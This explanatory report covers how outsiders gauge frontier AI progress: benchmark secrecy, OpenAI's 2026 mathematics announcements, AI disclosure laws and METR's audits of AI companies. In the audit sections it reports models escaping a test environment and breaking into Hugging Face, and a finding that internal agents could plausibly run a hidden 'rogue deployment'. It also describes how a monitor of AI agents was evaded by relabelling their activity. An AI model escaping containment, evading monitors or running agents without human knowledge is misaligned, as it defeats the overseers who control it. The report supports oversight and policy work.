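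Naam's evidence is therefore a reason to question what benchmark scores mean for both public and internal models. The internal models could still be better than the public ones. Someone who corrects for secrecy by adding the missing months of benchmark progress may estimate the next model's score well but still misjudge its effect on research.

Naam's figures also came from voluntary disclosures by companies. He could not repeat the analysis for Anthropic because it had not released comparable data. He calls it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to withhold such data. Secrecy makes it harder to discover whether AI is overrated or underrated.

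### Computing power, money, staff and leaks

When companies publish neither scores nor methods, outsiders have to use indirect evidence. Computing power seems the most solid, because chips are expensive and data centres are hard to hide. But a company divides its chips between training models, running experiments and serving customers, and rarely discloses the proportions. In December 2026 McCandlish wrote that people often overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models. Most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and many used far less.

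Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will underestimate how efficient the developer's methods are. If a company uses a fifth of the computing power they assume, they will think its methods are one-fifth as efficient as they really are, and may wrongly expect a rival with fewer chips to fall behind.

Revenue is easier to find out, but it measures demand for products already on sale. In the spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in the first three months of the year, a rate that would multiply it by 81 over a full year. Todd thought this rate unlikely to last, because the company could not get enough computing power to serve so many customers. Revenue may also become less informative as companies keep more models for their own use, since those models earn nothing directly.

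Employees know more than outsiders, but they find it hard to judge their own productivity. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little thought, and a company does not necessarily progress 12 times as fast when its employees finish their tasks 12 times as fast, since they may still have to wait for experiments to run or for colleagues to decide what to do next.

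Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means that AI was as valuable as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The figure may be accurate in some narrower sense, but outsiders can't tell which one the employees had in mind. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more precise questions.

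Records of what employees produce avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since AI writes much of the code and more code is not necessarily better. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

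Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power a, with everything else unchanged. If a is one-third, eight times as much code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2). If a is one-fifth, output rises by only about half. If AI has also made the code twice as long-winded, the useful increase is only fourfold, and the gains fall to about 60% and 30%. Outsiders can't observe any of these quantities directly, so even an accurate count of lines of code is consistent with a wide range of gains in research output.

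Leaks sometimes reveal what a company would never announce, but they rarely come with enough context to judge their importance. Axios, for example, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI employees had discussed whether to keep future models internal. Employees can discuss a policy that their company never adopts, so the story is weak evidence that either company will stop releasing its best models. If one did, past intervals between training and release would no longer help outsiders estimate how far it was ahead of the public record.

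## What happened when AI results in mathematics were announced before they were shown?

In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced several major mathematical results before outsiders could examine them, and the missing evidence misled both people who doubted the announcements and people who believed them. Most of the proofs held up once they appeared, so the doubters had underestimated OpenAI's models. But an announcement about the physics of subatomic particles suggested more than OpenAI had proved, and critics could not show this until they saw the work.

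Such errors should be easy to correct in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without using the model that found it or trusting the company that owns the model. The table shows what OpenAI made public at each stage. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI or its chosen experts made public | What outsiders could judge |
|---|---|---|
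| September 8 | Proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, with Lean code | Whether the theorem is true, but not where the ideas came from |
| September 21 | A count of "more than 100" solved problems | Almost nothing |
| October 6 | 722 manuscripts and the number of problems tried | Individual proofs and a rough success rate |
| October 26 | Announcement of a proof about Yang–Mills theory | Whether the five physicists who had the proof seemed trustworthy |
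| November 10 | Lean code for the Yang–Mills proof | Exactly what the model had proved |
| Later in November | The 1,147-page manuscript | The argument, and OpenAI's claims about related theories |

### A rumour and a proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

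OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They had started training a new model four days earlier, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too."

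OpenAI spent millions of dollars trying to match the rumoured result, but nobody had it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had instead solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

OpenAI divided its AI agents into groups and gave them different versions of the question. Some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, so OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the effort began. It proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time even though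 its energy stays finite.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI published both versions on September 8, three days after the agents finished. But The Next Web reported that the company had described the result to journalists before they could see the proof.

OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had produced about 300 billion tokens of text on all the problems together, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half of the output therefore went to other problems, and OpenAI reported no solution to any other Millennium problem that day.

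### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own results about 12 hours before OpenAI. They had obtained a computer-checked proof on August 22 and wanted to make it readable before publishing, but hurried after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Like the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study, they gave up quality for speed because they feared a rival.

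Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had chosen its approach after hearing about theirs, and whether it had benefited from the drafts they had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He said he was not accusing anyone, since he did not know what OpenAI's model had done. But he did allege that an OpenAI researcher had wanted Alpöge removed as an author of a joint paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Quanta Magazine found that the people involved gave different versions of these conversations.

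OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It acknowledged that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force and said it would not claim the Millennium Prize.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether OpenAI's agents drew on private drafts. OpenAI's Euler proof involves no outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's does, and Altman said the two approaches looked different. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does use a smooth outside force. Few people were pursuing that strategy, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Their papers were public, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the official problem explicitly allows such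 a force, so the agents could have found the strategy without private drafts. Only OpenAI has the training data and records that might show whether they did.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

To check a proof in Lean, someone has to write the theorem and every step of the argument as code. If Lean accepts the code, with no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem as written in the code is true. People still have to confirm that this is the theorem they meant to prove, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

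A paper can be wrong even when its accompanying Lean proof passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is negative when x is 0, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model's code passed, but only because it used the correct factors. Anyone who treated the code as a check on the original argument would have accepted a false proof.

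Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code and found several mismatches. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, but the code needs five. The paper therefore claims a stronger result than the corresponding code proves. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

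They do not say that the paper is wrong, and the theorem stands. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters for estimating AI progress, since an AI system solved the problem either way. It matters more to mathematicians who want to use the paper's intermediate results, because they can't rely on the code to verify them.

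Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, so automatic translation will never be completely reliable. People can still check a particular paper against its code, and companies can still label which part of the code corresponds to which lemma.

### A hundred unnamed solutions

On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". It named only Navier–Stokes and did not state how many problems the model had tried, which outsiders did not learn until October.

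Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the number of solutions alone, because an open problem can be a famous conjecture or a minor question that few people have tried to answer. Mathematicians also could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved the problems they were working on. In early October, as rumours of a large release spread, some rushed to publish their own AI-assisted work first, according to Hindustan Times.

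The claim turned out to be modest, because the October release contained solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI had just published a proof of a Millennium problem, so its recent record was a better basis for judging the claim than the lack of evidence.

### What mathematicians asked for

Mathematicians had objected to this kind of announcement before the Navier–Stokes proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), dated June 2, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It warns that companies often announce results in press releases or blog posts without the information experts need to evaluate them. It adds that such publicity can mislead people into treating success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning ability. The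 declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools and computing resources they use, credit earlier work and take responsibility for errors, and says companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards.

In August, OpenAI published ten more results, and some mathematicians criticised how it had credited earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covered their complaints.

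Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that there were 27 of them and that they objected to companies using open problems to measure their models. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by September 22 (Hairer, 2026, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*).

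OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members take no payment from AI companies. The group does not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue its internal research (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*). Hairer, a member, acknowledged that companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity, but thought that mathematicians who refused to give any could hardly complain about the results.

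AGMAI asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, draws on them. The most detailed advice concerns proofs that nobody at the company understands. The company should release them as soon as possible, cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, and deposit the work in a repository that no AI company controls. It should also name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Where they can, companies should formalise proofs in a language such as Lean. If this would take too long, they should say what remains unchecked.

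A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. AGMAI also made the more basic request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

### 372 results from 4,000 problems

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately, and major progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

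OpenAI also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was roughly 372 in 4,000, or 9%. Readers could not have worked this out from the manuscripts alone, because the same 372 families might have come from 400 problems, a success rate of 93%, or from 40,000, a success rate below 1%. A mathematician with ten similar problems should expect the model to solve about nine if the rate is 93%, one if it is 9%, and probably none if it is below 1%.

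The 9% figure is approximate because one family may answer several problems or make only partial progress on one. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved others. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Mowshowitz cites an outside ranking by which the release included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, or 18%.

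OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its subscription for heavy users. Counting failed attempts raises that figure. If they took equally long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each family it published (3 × 4,000 ÷ 372). That is still very little computing, but more than ten times the advertised figure.

OpenAI gave less information about failures in some releases than in others. In February it tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, and presented its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so readers knew from the start how many problems it had tried. Its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes ten successes, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it leaves out the number of other problems OpenAI had spent money on without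 solving.

A low success rate can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI gave most of the 4,000 problems to one agent with one prompt, but used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. With more effort, the model might have solved many more of them.

Outsiders can't confirm how much help the model had. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people should consider the claims about single agents "unverified" until they can use the model to repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The claims don't affect whether the proofs are correct, but they do affect estimates of the model's ability, because a model that solves a problem alone in three hours is much more capable than one that needs an expert to guide it through dozens of attempts.

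OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain errors. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later withdrew three of these. Three is a small number, but mathematicians may need years to study the remaining manuscripts.

Some mathematicians objected to the release whether or not the proofs were correct. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, argued that publishing so many files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

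### Yang–Mills and the five physicists

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. It immediately published a proof extending the Kakeya conjecture to any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns rotating a needle in as little space as possible. OpenAI also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined a group that would explain the disproof.

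OpenAI did not publish the third proof, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had given it a rigorous mathematical foundation. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

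OpenAI announced that its models had proved existence, which it described as part of the Millennium problem, and did not mention the mass gap. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists and let them decide when to release it. The company said its models produced the written proof on September 9 and finished the Lean version on October 16. By those dates, the public waited 47 days to learn that the proof existed and 62 days to see the code.

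The physicists said they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it. They later explained that OpenAI had approached them with an important claim they had not asked for, and that they felt responsible for checking it. They compared themselves to the moderators of a preprint server, who screen papers before posting them.

Critics answered that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the committee was withholding only the evidence others needed to challenge it. A moderator who withholds a paper does not post its title and summary. AGMAI also called for the material's immediate release.

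The critics had the better argument. The physicists had good reason to check the proof before endorsing it, but they could have published it with a warning that it was unchecked. Their caution would have made more sense if OpenAI had also stayed silent until they finished checking.

On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members had checked that the theorem in the code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They still withheld the manuscript, but within hours other people were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations, so withholding it no longer achieved much. The committee released the manuscript later that month, citing the controversy.

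The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had solved half of the Millennium problem, as it had implied. The problem's official description excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory, such as a mass gap. Roughly, a weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations leads to some theory, but not enough about that theory to identify it as the one physicists want. Critics said that OpenAI's proof was of this kind and so did not count as half of a solution. The committee thought that OpenAI had completed the existence part. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description and is a member of AGMAI, called the proof a "very important milestone" but guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still "pretty far off".

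OpenAI had also said that its work included a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics. Once the manuscript was public, critics objected that the proposed completion has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. The objection does not affect the proof, but readers of the announcement could easily have believed that AI had done far more for physics than it had. A specialist with the manuscript could have corrected that impression in October.

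### How OpenAI's releases measure up

The table compares two of OpenAI's releases with AGMAI's requests. OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof three weeks before AGMAI made the requests, so that column shows what OpenAI did without the advice.

| AGMAI's request | Navier–Stokes, September 8 | 722 manuscripts, October 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt release | Yes, after 3 days | Partly; 15 days after announcing the first 100 solutions |
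| Name of the model | No | No |
| Prompts | Described in outline | Mostly no |
| Time and cost | 88 hours, several million dollars | Average computing only |
| Failed attempts | Partly; number of problems tried not given | Total number of problems tried |
| Independent repository | No | No |
| Formal proof | Yes, but it differs from the paper | Many of the results |

Engadget reported that OpenAI had not published its prompts in October, although Mowshowitz quotes a line from a general prompt telling the model to solve each problem even if it was open. OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own collection on GitHub and kept earlier versions public when it made corrections. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that OpenAI was still looking for an alternative run by the mathematical community. The Yang–Mills release was much less prompt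 than either release in the table, even though it came after AGMAI's advice.

OpenAI openly rejected AGMAI's request to stop testing private models on advanced problems, saying it needed to keep evaluating them to develop tools for mathematics and science. Stopping might protect mathematicians from competing with models they can't use, but it would also remove one of the best sources of evidence about those models. The Navier–Stokes proof showed outsiders within days what a model still in training could do. If OpenAI had tested the model only on private benchmarks, outsiders might have had to wait until its release to find out.

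Mathematicians are also reconsidering how they give credit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends placing less value on being the first to prove a result, especially when AI can do it easily, and more on explaining proofs clearly. Such a change might have given Buckmaster and Alpöge less reason to rush out papers they were ashamed of. It would probably have less effect on OpenAI, which says it wants no academic credit for its models' discoveries. A company can get most of the publicity from announcing a proof, whereas an academic usually has to publish it to get credit.

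## What must AI companies disclose now, and who checks it?

California now requires large AI companies to publish safety plans, and the European Union requires them to report to officials on their most powerful models. Most of these duties begin only when a company releases a model. Information about internal models goes mainly to officials, who keep it confidential, and to outside assessors, whom the companies usually choose. None of the main laws requires a company to tell the public how capable its best internal model is.

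### What companies publish by choice

A system card for a leading model often runs to more than a hundred pages. It normally includes benchmark scores, a description of the safeguards, and the results of tests for deception, other unwanted behaviour, and the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It usually leaves out the model's size and design, the computing power used to train it, most details of its training data, and the versions the company tried and abandoned.

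Companies also decide when to publish, and sometimes whether to. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on significant new models, though arguably the promise did not cover timing.

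The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, such as whether the company has revealed how much computing power it used in training, and give a point for each yes. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen to 40.

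Much of the rise in 2024 occurred because the researchers asked companies for information directly. On average, each company answered about 17 questions with facts it had never made public. The fall in 2025 is partly due to new questions and newly added companies, so it probably exaggerates how much more secretive individual companies became.

Companies did worst on training data, training compute, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. Of these gaps, the one in training compute most hampers estimates of progress in AI methods. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the leading laboratories scored in between. IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by explaining how it trains them.

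### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to publish any benchmark scores.

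SB 53 covers internal models, but mostly out of public view. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal models companies should disclose. A company could probably comply without giving officials any of its model's test scores.

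A company may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

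The law may also fail to cover some important models. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If he counted operations as the law does, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish release reports on them, although it published system cards anyway. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

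New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, with similar allowances for redaction, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise the companies.

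The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Most leading Western developers have signed at least part of it, but Meta refused.

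Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed model report, including test results, when it puts a model on the European market. The report must describe how the company has used the model itself, for example to develop other models. The public gets at most a summary, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Officials who receive trade secrets must keep them confidential, so a company has less excuse for withholding them from the AI Office than from the public.

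It is less clear what the EU can demand about a model that never goes on sale. The preamble to the AI Act excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes training data for a commercial model is arguably essential to a product, but the text does not settle the question.

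| Law | What the public learns | What officials learn | Models kept internal | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of risks at release | Periodic summary of risks from internal use; serious incidents | Covered, but details go to officials | Company may redact public documents and must explain why |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Periodic reports; serious incidents | Covered, but details go to officials | Similar to California |
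| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; sometimes a summary of the model report | Full model report at release; serious incidents | Mostly outside the rules until release | Officials receive them in confidence |

None of these laws requires a company to tell the public how many versions of a model it tested before reporting a score. By contrast, drug companies must register many of their trials in advance, and AGMAI has asked for counts of failed attempts in mathematics.

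Congress could still override parts of the state laws. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have replaced significant parts of them with federal rules.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and reports that they agreed to independent evaluations.

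Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so companies will choose auditors up to a month before they know what standards they must meet. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors may publish under their contracts.

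### METR's reviews

METR has done most of the outside checking so far. Its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' best internal models and had each company answer a detailed questionnaire about the models' abilities, uses and monitoring. Its main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). Nobody could have judged this well from public information, because it depends on how closely the companies watch their own agents.

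Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and lets METR read fuller versions. In May, METR reviewed the February report's section on the danger that AI might automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It based its agreement partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had automated any important field.

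That last argument works for a public model, because thousands of customers would have noticed and some would have said so. It would be much weaker for an internal model, whose only users are employees bound by confidentiality.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report in the autumn. The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR again agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

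The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

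*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3. Only an assessor who had seen both versions could point out the difference.

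### What assessors see and who can redact

A review begins with an agreement about what the assessors will examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining access to computer systems, staff and documents, because staff may know that a documented safeguard is patchy, and a direct test may show that staff are wrong too.

In March 2026, for instance, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get around the system that monitors its AI agents. The system watched only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He could change one setting to give an agent's activity a different label, and the monitor would miss it. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

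Assessors have usually had narrower or shorter access than they would like. In January, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) noted that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so many records to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

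Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

After the assessors write a draft, the company checks it for errors and secrets. What the company may remove varies greatly between reviews, even at the same company.

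| Review | Company's control over publication | What readers can find out about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | METR did not need their approval | METR removed some context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the agreed description of scope and terms | The report explains how much the redactions matter |
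| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
| METR's employee-level access at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the contents |
| SecureBio's review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio needs approval to publish | The public may see nothing |

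METR puts a redaction summary at the top of its two November reports on Anthropic. Its study of research speed also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by AI, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence under separate headings. Readers can use such a list to see which conclusions would still hold if the non-public evidence turned out to be wrong.

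These notices have limits. METR explains that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Readers who learn that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence also don't know which way that evidence points unless the assessor says so, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring in October.

### Proposals for regular audits

Several proposals would make outside checks routine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits similar to financial audits, with four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they considered the best of existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out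 an audit at the third or fourth level.

Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen within days if a company changes its model.

Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping assessors permanently inside AI companies, much as American regulators station at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Assessors could take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and eventually to the government.

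They also discuss a weaker arrangement, in which an exit clause lets a company block publication of the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, though readers would then see mostly favourable reports. The list of reviews would at least show how many results were missing, as a register of drug trials does.

### One score, several channels

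Suppose a large company finishes training a model on February 1, 2027, and starts using it internally. The model scores 80% on a test of AI research skills, while the company's best public model scores 60%. The company releases the new model worldwide on August 1. The table shows what happens to the 80% score under existing rules and, in two rows, under the proposal for permanent assessors.

| Channel | Who learns something | What they learn | When |
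|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | AI Office | That a very large model exists or is on its way | Within two weeks of the company knowing it will pass the threshold, possibly before February |
| Permanent assessors (proposed) | A few people inside the company | The score and how the company ran the test | Within days |
| SB 53 summary on internal use | California officials | The risks, with the score only if the company includes it | By about May 1 |
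| Assessors' quarterly report (proposed) | Everyone | The score, or that the company redacted it | By about May 1 |
| EU model report | AI Office | Test results and methods | About August 1 |
| SB 53 release report | Everyone | A summary of the risks | August 1 |
| System card | Everyone | The score, if the company chose to include that test | Usually August 1, sometimes later |

For six months, an outsider relying on required public documents would think the company's best score was 60%. Quarterly reports would cut that to about three months. If the company never released the model, the last three rows would disappear and the public might never see the score. To prevent this, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report internal models' scores on a few relevant benchmarks after every major update, and at least every 90 days. Their proposal would let companies give the most sensitive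 details only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

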